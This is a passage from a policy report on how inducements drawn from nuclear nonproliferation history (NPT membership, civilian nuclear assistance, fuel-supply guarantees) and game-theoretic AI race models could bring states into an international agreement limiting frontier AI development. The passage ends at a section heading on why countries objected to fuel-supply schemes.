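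Verdier finds all three groups in the history of the NPT. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly and would probably have settled for less than the treaty offered. South Korea needed separate treatment after it arranged to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor then under construction, promised to keep its military presence in the country, and blocked the sale. India would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed, which they would not do. He adds that disarming would have weakened their promises to defend other countries, so meeting India's demand might have lost them existing members.

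States that would need persuading to join an AI agreement could be grouped in a similar way. A country with few chips and no model of its own would probably join for a small inducement. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which have trained models above the MIRI draft's ceiling, might want a separate deal. India may again belong to the group needing the largest inducement, since its government claims a right to develop its own models.

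### The evidence from treaty membership

Verdier tested his model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. His main sample covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. He estimated how different conditions changed the rate at which countries that had not yet ratified did so.

| Condition | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry with another state | −41% |
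| Defense guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| US aid per person, one standard deviation above average | +4% |
| Income per person, one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| The years 1977–91 | −50% |

The results fit the model fairly well. States with dangerous rivals had more to gain from a bomb, and they held back from signing. So did rich and populous states, which could better afford one. American aid made little difference, although it was general economic and military aid and not a payment for signing.

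The low rate for 1977–91 fits the idea that the penalty for staying out matters. The countries that exported nuclear technology disagreed, and their coordinating group did not meet for thirteen years, so a state outside the treaty could more easily find a supplier. But the Cold War ended just as the exporters began to cooperate again, so Verdier's figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

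The figure for defense guarantees also calls for some caution. In his first analysis, guarantees had no statistically significant effect. An effect appeared only when he treated the Rio Pact, which links the United States with Latin American countries, separately from other alliances. Its members were unusually slow to ratify, and he could not readily explain why. Many of the guarantees in his data also predate the NPT. In those cases, the data show that already protected states joined sooner, which is weaker evidence that a new guarantee would persuade a reluctant state.

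### The reward for looking hard to persuade

Separate deals work only if the buyer knows the least each state would accept. In the example, the middle state would accept 2 but would receive 9 if it could pass for the high-cost state. The low-cost state has the same reason to pretend.

Thompson and Verdier consider a buyer that knows the general spread of costs but not each state's cost. Every state then claims to have the highest cost, so separate deals would total 27, the same as the uniform treaty, and take three sets of negotiations instead of one. The buyer does better to announce a single offer and let each state decide whether to take it. Thompson and Verdier build on a 2007 model by Harstad, in which countries drag out negotiations to hide what they really want. A uniform offer removes this reason to delay because nothing a state reveals will change the terms.

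But a uniform offer makes the most reluctant states much more expensive to include. An offer of 2 wins the first two states for a total of 4, while an offer of 9 wins all three for 27. Including the high-cost state now adds 23, compared with 9 when the buyer knew everyone's costs. The buyer is therefore more likely to leave that state out when costs are secret.

Some governments have used their nuclear programs to bargain for concessions. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence estimate that described several such cases among allies. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had demanded more military help and firmer defense commitments, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa. Over the next four decades, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia also threatened to seek nuclear weapons unless the United States met their demands.

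Volpe argues that a state's bargaining position is strongest when it first becomes able to make the material for a bomb. Before that, its threat to build one is not very credible. Further progress makes the threat stronger but makes a promise to stop harder to believe, and a mature program is also harder to reverse. Many of these programs also had other purposes, so the demands do not prove that a government built its program to trade it for concessions.

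An AI program could serve the same purpose for much less money. Training a model at the MIRI draft's ceiling costs a few million dollars, so a government could start a national project partly to have something to give up. States offering inducements could limit this by basing their offers on facts that inspectors can check, such as how many chips a country had on a past date, rather than on announced plans. Even then, the countries that had built the most would receive the most, and poorer countries that had shown restraint could reasonably call this unfair.

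### Sharing technology with a rival who is behind

Verdier's buyer makes a single offer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper labeled preliminary, instead follows two rivals over many rounds of an AI race. The leader offers the laggard some of its older technology in return for an end to the laggard's research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects what they do with it.

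Both players would like to be first to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both players.
3. A discovery that advances the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI. If so, the race is over.
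4. If one player is ahead, it decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other. This knowledge causes no new failures, because the leader has already tried it out.

An ordinary discovery is worth a fixed amount in every later round. A player keeps the whole amount while it alone has the discovery, and the two players split it once both have it. The first player to reach transformative AI gains a further benefit in every later round, and the other suffers a loss in each of those rounds.

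Under the deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the deal, they race from then on. The leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the laggard keeps gaining knowledge.

Whether both sides prefer this to racing depends on the gap. In Stafford and Trager's main numerical case, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A player gains 0.9 a round from an ordinary discovery and 1 a round from winning the race, but loses 4 if it loses the race. Each player also loses an average of 0.25 a round to failures for every player doing research. Each round of delay reduces a payoff's value by 5%.

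| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. At a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. Withholding a discovery earns the leader 0.9 a round instead of 0.45, a gain worth up to about 9 in total after discounting. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 5 a round, or about 100 in total from the moment the race ends. Even a modest chance of defeat is therefore enough to make the leader share, but that chance shrinks as the gap grows.

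Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would stop but the leader would not share, whatever the gap between them, because losing would no longer hurt the leader enough to make sharing worthwhile.

Some deals held even when the leader could not observe the laggard's research. To cheat, the laggard would have to pay for secret research and risk an accident that revealed it. When transformative AI is likely to be far off, the chance of winning may not justify that expense and risk.

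### Why cash can fail where technology works

A leader could pay the laggard to stop racing without sharing any technology with it. A single large payment fails if nobody can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

A less obvious weakness of regular payments is that the leader continues its research while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows. At some point the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard expects this and does better to start racing shortly before that point. The leader expects that too, so it stops paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to start racing earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every step back to the beginning, so the two never reach a deal.

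Shared technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume racing, a threat that gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In other cases, cash can work where sharing does not.

Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the laggard use its technology over the internet without explaining how it works. As an inducement for small states, this would probably have the same weakness as cash. A country that only has access to a foreign model does not get better at building its own, so it has little to threaten the supplier with if that access is cut off.

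An agreement like the MIRI draft would change part of this argument, because the leader would have to stop too. The gap would no longer grow, and a laggard that had stopped could still threaten to restart. Regular payments might then last longer than they do in the model.

Countries that refused to stop would get closer to a leader that had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leader and a follower, in which knowledge spreads from the leader's work and closes part of the gap each month. A state that is too far behind to be worth paying today could become worth paying after a few years, so its government might do better to wait for a higher offer.

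### What a distant laggard can ask for

Most states with small AI sectors are much further behind than the laggard in these models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a gap small enough for each side to worry about the other. A country that has never trained a large model does not worry the leaders in this way. In Stafford and Trager's numerical case, the leader would offer such a country nothing. Where ordinary discoveries are worth less, a distant laggard gives up the race without payment.

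The exception is a laggard whose projects could hurt others. If failures would do enough harm, the leader in Stafford and Trager's model will share technology however large the gap is, to prevent accidents in the laggard's research. A weak state with no chance of winning then gets its bargaining power from the harm it could do.

Whether weak states have this power depends on whose research creates the danger. In Stafford and Trager's model, anyone who does research can cause a failure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that the risk depends only on how far the most advanced developer is ahead of safety research. They model two companies, though they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In the equilibrium where the companies show restraint, the one behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause. On these assumptions,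 the company behind adds no danger until it catches up, so the leader would have no safety reason to pay it to stop.

For superintelligence, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the truth, and under it most small states have little to offer in return for an inducement. But a developer well behind the frontier can still do lesser harm, for example with a model that helps criminals break into computer systems. A country with no AI project of its own can also matter if it hosts large data centers or could shelter a developer that wanted to escape the limits.

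Weak states might get more by bargaining together. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* holds that middle powers can neither compete seriously in the race to superintelligence nor make a superpower stop on their own, and proposes that they act collectively to deter its development. A group that included states producing chips or chipmaking equipment could demand far more than its poorer members could alone, provided the stronger members did not settle separately.

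### Part bargain, part cartel

These models cover what it takes to win over a single state. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) ask how the nuclear regime could hold so many states at once. They argue that it needed both the grand bargain and the cartel that are commonly used to explain it. On the grand bargain view, most countries accepted the NPT because it served their interests. On the cartel view, the United States and the Soviet Union together forced everyone else to go without nuclear weapons.

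Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers coerced them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers could manage it only because few states needed it. The willing states benefited from this coercion too. In a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Hal Brands summarizes Coe and Vaynman's theory as saying that states hold back largely because they expect the great powers to keep other nuclear aspirants from getting the bomb. Verdier's data offer weak support, since countries tended to ratify sooner when their neighbors had.

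The superpowers had to work together to share the burden of enforcement and to keep either one from exploiting the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman attribute their willingness to cooperate to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused within each alliance, France in the American one and China in the Soviet one. Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, doubts this. He thinks the Soviet Union cared more about West Germany, and that the two powers reached an agreement mainly because each could now destroy the other.

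Nuti's explanation is the more encouraging one for AI because it rests on a shared fear of catastrophe. The United States and China would need a similar fear to enforce a halt together, and they have only begun to talk about the risks.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, inducements have to win over only enough states for the leading powers to afford to coerce the rest. The MIRI draft is strong on the cartel between the two leading powers but offers other states little in return for accepting limits. The more governments refuse, the more the two powers would have to spend on enforcement.

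The nuclear cartel is weakening. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a Quincy Institute brief, argues that great-power competition is eroding the cooperation that once supported the nonproliferation regime. Bell et al. (2023) expect the United States to have to "pay more" for nonproliferation deals as its sources of influence decline.

### Why the sums are harder for AI

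Verdier's model assumes that everyone knows what each state would gain by arming and what arming would cost. With AI, even the governments themselves do not know the gains and costs. Forecasts of what AI could do for poor countries range from adding a few percent to national income to delivering a century of development in ten years. Governments may sincerely believe either forecast, and one that believes the higher will ask for much more than one that believes the lower.

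The cost of building a dangerous system, c, is also falling. If c fell threefold in a year, as the compute needed for a given capability has, it would drop from 2 to about 0.67 in the worked example. The three states would then need payments of about 0.3, 3.3 and 10.3, so even the low-cost state would need one.

Verdier's nuclear powers also act as one buyer, but the United States and China may bid against each other for a small state's support. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons program when suppliers form a cartel, and that rivalry among great powers makes a cartel harder to maintain. If one supplier of AI chips ignored a ban on sales to outsiders, the penalty for staying out could fall to zero. The payments in the example would then rise to 0, 3 and 10, and a uniform offer would cost 30.

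The race models are also limited to two players. A global agreement would involve well over a hundred governments, and paying one to stop achieves little if another takes its place. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows for any number of competing developers. It concludes that having few developers makes violations easier to detect but does not remove the cost of setting up and verifying each deal. With many states, those costs multiply and cheating becomes harder to detect.

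A large number of states also creates a holdout problem if the agreement works only when all of them join. Verdier's buyer gains something from each state that joins, so it can drop the most expensive one and keep the rest. Suppose instead that the agreement is worth 50 to the buyer if all three states join and nothing if any stays out. Once the buyer has paid 2 to the middle state, the high-cost state could demand up to 50, because the agreement is worthless without it. Either of the other two could try the same thing by waiting to sign last.

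How serious this is depends on whether an AI agreement could survive with some states outside it. If a single holdout could build superintelligence, even a weak state with enough chips could demand a very large payment. If the coalition's control over chip supplies would keep a holdout harmless for many years, the coalition could leave it out, as the nuclear powers did with India, and the price would fall toward the value of what the state gives up by joining.

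## Civilian technology in return for restraint

Civilian nuclear technology was the first inducement that governments offered on a large scale to states giving up a class of weapons. It suited the purpose because a country that renounced the bomb could still have reactors, radiotherapy and trained physicists, which made up for part of the loss. Under the NPT, other countries promised to help it get them.

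### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

After the Second World War, the United States tried to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons by guarding its technology and buying up the world's uranium and thorium. President Dwight Eisenhower abandoned this policy in December 1953 with a speech to the UN General Assembly known as Atoms for Peace. He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electric power. The Arms Control Association attributes the change largely to competition with the Soviet Union, which would soon be able to offer such help itself. American officials feared that it would win a propaganda victory in developing countries.

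The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never held the large stock of uranium that Eisenhower had described. Suppliers mostly dealt directly with recipients, through agreements covering reactors, fuel and training. A recipient promised not to use these supplies for weapons, but it usually remained free to build weapons by other means.

The NPT extended the restraint to all of a country's nuclear activities. Under Articles I and II, the nuclear powers agree not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them, and the non-nuclear members agree not to receive or make them (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Article III requires the non-nuclear members to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

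Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that are able to help must also contribute to peaceful nuclear energy elsewhere, especially in countries without nuclear weapons, and must consider the needs of developing regions.

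States without nuclear weapons won much of this during the negotiations. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 recognized the right to nuclear energy, but made helping other countries a right, not a duty. In September, Mexico proposed making it a duty, and the two powers included this in their next draft, in January 1968. That spring, states in the General Assembly got the wording about equipment, materials and developing regions added.

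States without nuclear weapons also won Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. At the time, engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and extract gas. The idea failed, so the promise is now worthless. Any inducement that depends on a single technology carries the same risk.

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 1, 1968. Intelligence agencies had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire nuclear weapons. Only five more countries have since built them, and one of these, South Africa, gave them up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). The treaty may be only part of the reason, since alliances and the cost of weapons also held countries back.

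### Whether the treaty was a trade

On the usual grand bargain view, most states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament. The political scientist Dane Swango disputes that technology was part of the exchange. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) summarizes his argument that if the treaty had been such a trade, the negotiators should have shared an understanding that they were exchanging nuclear assistance for restraint. Swango found no such understanding in the diplomatic documents. He also found that the United States was unwilling to use its nuclear fuel supplies to force countries to join.

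Two other facts support Swango. Suppliers were already helping countries that had made no general promise to avoid nuclear weapons, so a government did not need the treaty to get a reactor. Mexico had also signed a Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons in February 1967, months before it asked for a duty to share technology, so it had little restraint of its own left to offer and was improving the terms for everyone.

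O'Mahoney's reply concerns what suppliers did once the NPT existed. In 1969 President Richard Nixon told his officials there should be no "arm twisting" of other countries over the treaty. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it had developed with a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water. Five days later, the White House ordered a review of its policy on the treaty. Canada tightened its export rules that December and began insisting it would make no nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified it.

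Three important holdouts soon felt the change:

- Canada told Italy that it would supply uranium only if Italy ratified.
- Canada set the same condition for supplying reactors to South Korea. Verdier and several other scholars credit American pressure for South Korea's decision, but O'Mahoney finds that the Canadian threat was decisive.
- The United States led Japan to worry that its supplies depended on ratification. It also had to withdraw secret advice from Henry Kissinger, who had told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions.

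South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. O'Mahoney considers the pressure crucial, though he does not think supply was their only concern.

Swango and O'Mahoney write mostly about different years, so both can be right. The negotiators of the 1960s may not have meant to trade technology for restraint, though suppliers may have done so after 1974. But those suppliers mainly threatened to withdraw supplies that these countries already depended on. Offering technology to a country that has never relied on it may be much less persuasive.

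Developing countries now treat Article IV of the NPT as an obligation the nuclear powers owe them, whatever its negotiators intended. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states with 116 members in the treaty, repeatedly reminds the nuclear powers of this obligation, according to BASIC's *Keeping the Non in the Non Nuclear Weapons States* (2018).

### What the IAEA delivers

The IAEA's technical cooperation program is the most regular form of assistance under this promise. A government agrees on priorities with the agency and then proposes projects. Agency staff assess them and the Board of Governors approves them, normally in two-year cycles. The agency then sends experts, trains local staff and buys equipment.

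Much of this nuclear assistance is for purposes other than electricity, such as starting radiotherapy at a hospital, tracing groundwater with isotopes, or breeding sterile insects to suppress a farm pest. Around 150 countries and territories take part, including most of the poorest.

The money comes mainly from a fund whose annual target has recently been close to €100 million. The agency suggests a share for each member, but contributions are voluntary. Some donors also pay for particular projects, and recipients pay 5% of the cost of their national ones. Inspections, however, are funded from the regular budget, which members must pay. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades because it makes funding for inspections more secure than funding for assistance.

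€100 million divided equally among 150 recipients would be about €670,000 each. That can help a country with one cancer hospital substantially, but a large power reactor costs several billion dollars. The larger benefits of civilian nuclear technology come from deals with individual suppliers.

The program is also a weak reason to join the NPT, because it is open to every IAEA member. Pakistan has received assistance for decades without joining the treaty. But the agency can withhold help from a country that breaks the rules. In 2007 its board stopped or restricted 22 of 55 projects involving Iran, after the UN Security Council limited nuclear assistance to the country.

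### Evidence that assistance helps spread weapons

An inducement defeats its purpose if it gives a country the means to do what it has promised not to do. The clearest evidence of this danger concerns the most sensitive nuclear technology. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) covers help with designing or building a weapon, supplies of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help with building plants that could produce such material. Twelve countries received at least one of these kinds of assistance between 1945 and 2000.

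He compared the rates at which 156 countries, with and without such help, acquired nuclear weapons. After he adjusted for wealth, industry, rivals, allies and other differences, countries that had received sensitive help acquired weapons at about eight times the rate of those that had not. The result held when he compared recipients only with similar countries, and when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan from the data.

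The size of the effect is very uncertain, because only nine countries acquired weapons in this period and only those three had received sensitive help. Kroenig's standard error implies that the true rate could be from about 2 to 28 times as high. But the individual histories make a causal effect believable. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its uranium enrichment plant was working. Iraq, which had little outside help, tried several enrichment methods in the 1980s and failed with most of them. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help, was refused, and never built a bomb.

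However, this is not a good test of the NPT's promise. China, Israel and Pakistan were all outside the treaty when they received this help, and much of it was plainly military. Kroenig also left out research and power reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges, which make up most ordinary civilian assistance.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received more assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that even ordinary assistance, such as training scientists and supplying reactors, increases the risk.

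His explanation is that civilian help changes what a government wants as well as what it can do. Once scientists learn to handle radioactive material and run reactors, a nuclear weapon becomes a realistic option. South Africa started with American help for a civilian program, and its policymakers later said that the weapons program had come out of a "technological can-do mentality".

Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, contains an earlier version of the analysis and gives the size of the effects. The table compares them with Kroenig's.

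| Condition | Outcome | Change in rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more civilian nuclear agreement | Starting a weapons program | +11% | Fuhrmann's dissertation |
| Advanced industry | Starting a weapons program | +325% | Fuhrmann's dissertation |
| Military rivalry | Starting a weapons program | +868% | Fuhrmann's dissertation |
| Sensitive assistance | Acquiring weapons | +711% | Kroenig |
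| Sensitive assistance, only among states with a weapons program | Acquiring weapons | +338% | Kroenig |

The 11% increase applies to each agreement, so signing several has a larger effect. Argentina signed eight more between 1968 and 1978, the year it began a weapons program. Fuhrmann puts the combined increase at 88% (eight times 11%), but effects in this kind of model multiply, which would make it about 130%.

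Counting agreements is a crude way to measure assistance. By this count, Luxembourg received more nuclear cooperation than India (63 agreements to 39), probably because deals with the European Community counted for every member. An agreement to exchange scientists counts as much as one to build a reactor, and some agreements lead to no deliveries.

It is also hard to tell whether the assistance or the interest in a bomb came first. A government that secretly wants weapons has a good reason to ask for civilian help. Fuhrmann also finds, in a companion study of the same agreements, that suppliers gave assistance largely to strengthen allies and the enemies of their enemies. Many of these countries are in dangerous regions and would have wanted a bomb anyway. Fuhrmann adjusts for rivalries and past disputes, but these capture only part of what a government fears.

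Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This was so even though the agency also inspects its members, which might be expected to make its assistance safer. Fuel-cycle projects are a small part of the agency's work, so the finding is not a reason to stop helping hospitals and farmers.

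### Evidence that assistance brought states into the treaty

American officials long argued over whether to deny nuclear technology to other countries or supply it to draw them into the nonproliferation system, an approach that the National Academies call "constructive engagement". Studies of weapons programs seem to support denial, but Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny* that these studies leave out what suppliers received in return.

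She examined how governments decided whether to join nonproliferation agreements. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers made their assistance conditional on joining, which she finds was effective in persuading states. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined the NPT partly to get Western nuclear technology. After joining, a state had to accept inspections and would face greater consequences if it later sought a bomb.

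Case studies like these can show that officials cared about nuclear supplies, but they cannot easily show how many countries would have joined the NPT without those supplies. There is also some evidence against a general trade of technology for membership. O'Mahoney cites Fuhrmann's finding that NPT members were on average no more likely than other countries to receive civilian nuclear technology, and by one measure were less likely to sign an agreement with a supplier. If members got no more than outsiders, Article IV's promise was not much of an incentive.

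O'Mahoney thinks this average hides the cases in which supply mattered most. Suppliers have no need to threaten a country that is glad to join, and before 1974 they hardly tried using threats. A fifty-year average would therefore be weak evidence about Italy or Japan in 1975.

### How both can be true

Nuclear assistance can make a country more able to build a bomb and also bring it into a treaty that makes building one harder. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what the country receives, when, and what it has to accept in return. Much of the assistance that helped weapons programs came before the NPT or went to countries outside it. Gibbons mainly studies the period after 1974, when suppliers asked for more in return.

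In one version of the model in Fuhrmann's dissertation, countries that had signed the NPT started weapons programs at about a tenth of the rate of similar countries that had not. By this rough estimate, about 25 more civilian agreements would cancel out the effect of signing. But the treaty's effect is not statistically significant when he uses different start dates for the programs. Countries that signed may also have been less interested in weapons to begin with, so signing probably caused only part of the difference.

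North Korea experienced both effects. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 of its nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor for it in 1965, which gave the country much of the knowledge it needed for a bomb. In 1985 the Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors. Membership eventually brought in inspectors, who discovered in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea still had the knowledge from its Soviet training when it left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a weapon in 2006.

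A supplier can keep using a good as an inducement for years if the recipient has to keep buying it, as with fuel. The supplier gives up that influence if it teaches the recipient to make the good itself, because the recipient keeps the knowledge after the supplier leaves. This helps explain why the threat to withhold uranium worked on Italy, which still needed it.

The influence also depends on having few competitors. Russia now dominates nuclear reactor exports, and the United States has only a small share of the market. Egypt joined the NPT partly to get Western technology, but has since turned to Russia for its first nuclear power plant without accepting the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement.

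### Weaker promises for chemistry and biology

The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons contain similar but much weaker promises. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, calls for the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. It also bars members from keeping trade restrictions that conflict with the convention. Unlike Article IV of the NPT, however, it does not oblige richer members to help poorer ones.

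The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers courses, fellowships, research grants and support for laboratories. Roughly a tenth of its annual budget of about €80 million goes to international cooperation, and that share also has to pay for preparing countries for chemical attacks. In 2023 the organization opened a new laboratory and training center, funded largely by voluntary contributions.

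Developing countries have complained more about export controls than about the small budget. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich countries, coordinates export restrictions on chemicals and biological materials that could be used in weapons. Iran, Cuba and others argue that a country that has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention should not face such restrictions from fellow members. The exporters answer that the convention forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they need controls to make sure they don't.

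Members agreed in 2011 on a framework for carrying out Article XI, but it settled little of this argument. Their review conferences in 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of disputes over chemical weapons in Syria. That also left the developing countries' requests without an agreed answer.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers even less. Its Article X, in force since 1975, promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. No international organization carries this out. A support unit of about four people in Geneva organizes the meetings and runs a database where countries can post offers and requests for help. Any assistance depends on what individual governments choose to give.

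Many developing countries in the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to tie assistance to stronger enforcement. In the 1990s members negotiated a protocol that would have introduced inspections and a body to promote cooperation. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and neither the inspections nor the body was created. In 2022 members set up a working group to try again, with a permanent mechanism for cooperation among its tasks. The group came close to agreeing on a mechanism in December 2024 but could not reach consensus. It can continue until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

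Even so, more than 180 countries have joined each convention. Most of them had no chemical or biological weapons and did not want any, so they gave up little, and a vague promise was enough. The complaints grew where the rules affected ordinary industry. A limit on training AI models would affect civilian work much more directly, and a promise as weak as Article X would probably satisfy few of the governments that asked for access to AI at the United Nations.

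### Why AI is harder to divide

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has been a great advantage to suppliers of nuclear technology. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, uranium is usually enriched to at least 90% for weapons and 2% to 3% for reactor fuel. A country can therefore run a reactor on fuel that will not explode like a bomb, and inspectors can measure how much material it has and what kind. The division between civilian and weapons material is imperfect, because an enrichment plant can make either and spent fuel contains plutonium, but it has allowed suppliers to share a good deal of useful technology while holding back the most dangerous part.

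AI chips have no equivalent of low-enriched fuel. The H100s that run a hospital's diagnostic software could also help train a dangerous general-purpose model. Much the same methods produce both kinds of model, so an engineer who learns to train one has learned most of what is needed to train the other. Unlike uranium, a trained model is also easy to copy.

An agreement can separate safe uses from dangerous ones by the amount of computing power, as the MIRI draft does with its ceilings. But unlike the uranium enrichment needed for a bomb, which is fixed by physics, the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as training methods improve. Chips that were safe to supply could be enough to train such a model a few years later.

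Stafford and Trager model an exchange in which a leader shares technology in return for a laggard's restraint. They cite the NPT as a precedent and think civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons. To make the exchange measurable, they suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. This creates a difficulty, because the leader would be sharing an earlier stage of the same technology it wants the laggard to stop developing, whereas suppliers under the NPT share a neighboring technology and withhold the weapon itself.

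This helps a deal between two rivals last, but it would seriously weaken a worldwide halt, because every country that received the research would be closer to being able to break the agreement successfully.

Finished applications would be a safer offer. A coalition could provide tools for reading medical scans, forecasting harvests or tutoring children, much as the IAEA helps with radiotherapy and pest control. The MIRI draft would already allow such tools, so helping with them would concede little. But relying on them would leave countries such as India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo dependent on foreign developers, and their governments object to that dependence.

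## Guaranteed supply in place of domestic production

Suppliers of nuclear fuel have faced similar objections to dependence for half a century. They wanted other countries to buy reactor fuel abroad instead of building plants to make it, although the NPT allows such plants. Few of these countries had one. The suppliers' offers are the closest precedent for a limit on AI development, under which states would also give up a civilian activity, in most cases before starting it, and rely on foreigners for the product.

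### How fuel plants bring a country close to a bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5%, so a plant has to enrich the uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. About seven of every 1,000 natural uranium atoms are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the others leaves seven in 140, or 5%. Removing another 132 leaves seven in eight, close to weapons grade.

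Most of the work therefore comes before the uranium is enriched enough for a reactor. The table assumes the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power reactors | 78% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 92% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

An enrichment plant just big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for 20 to 30 bombs a year, at 25 kilograms each. The Arms Control Association (2026) points out that centrifuges also fit into small or underground sites, where inspectors may not find them.

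Reprocessing provides plutonium instead. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which stays in the highly radioactive spent fuel until a plant dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium. A large power reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. A country with either kind of plant could obey the NPT for years, then leave the treaty and build a weapon quickly.

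### Dividing suppliers from users

President George W. Bush called in February 2004 for a halt to the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. About 15 countries could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at the time, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2006 his administration proposed the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP). According to the U.S. Department of Energy, countries with advanced nuclear industries would guarantee fuel to those that agreed to forgo both. The suppliers would later take back the spent fuel, which would appeal to a country with one or two reactors and nowhere to bury the waste. But the take-back plan depended on recycling technology that nobody had yet demonstrated.

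*Minimizing Proliferation Risk in the Expansion of Nuclear Energy* (Tobey, 2006) lists similar proposals from Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, for multinational control, and from President Vladimir Putin of Russia for international fuel centers.

The American plan soon lost its main condition, that members give up domestic fuel programs. The statement of principles that GNEP's members signed did not require this, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The report left open whether developing states would find such offers attractive enough to accept. The plan may have encouraged enrichment, since Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa showed new interest in it around 2006, partly because they feared being classed permanently as buyers. In 2009 the Obama administration dropped the American recycling program, and with it the prospect of taking back other countries'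 spent fuel.

An AI agreement could cause a similar rush. If governments expected a ban on large training runs from a certain date, some would try to train a national model first. An enrichment plant takes years to build, but a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling takes a few months and costs a few million dollars.

### Why countries with no plans to enrich objected

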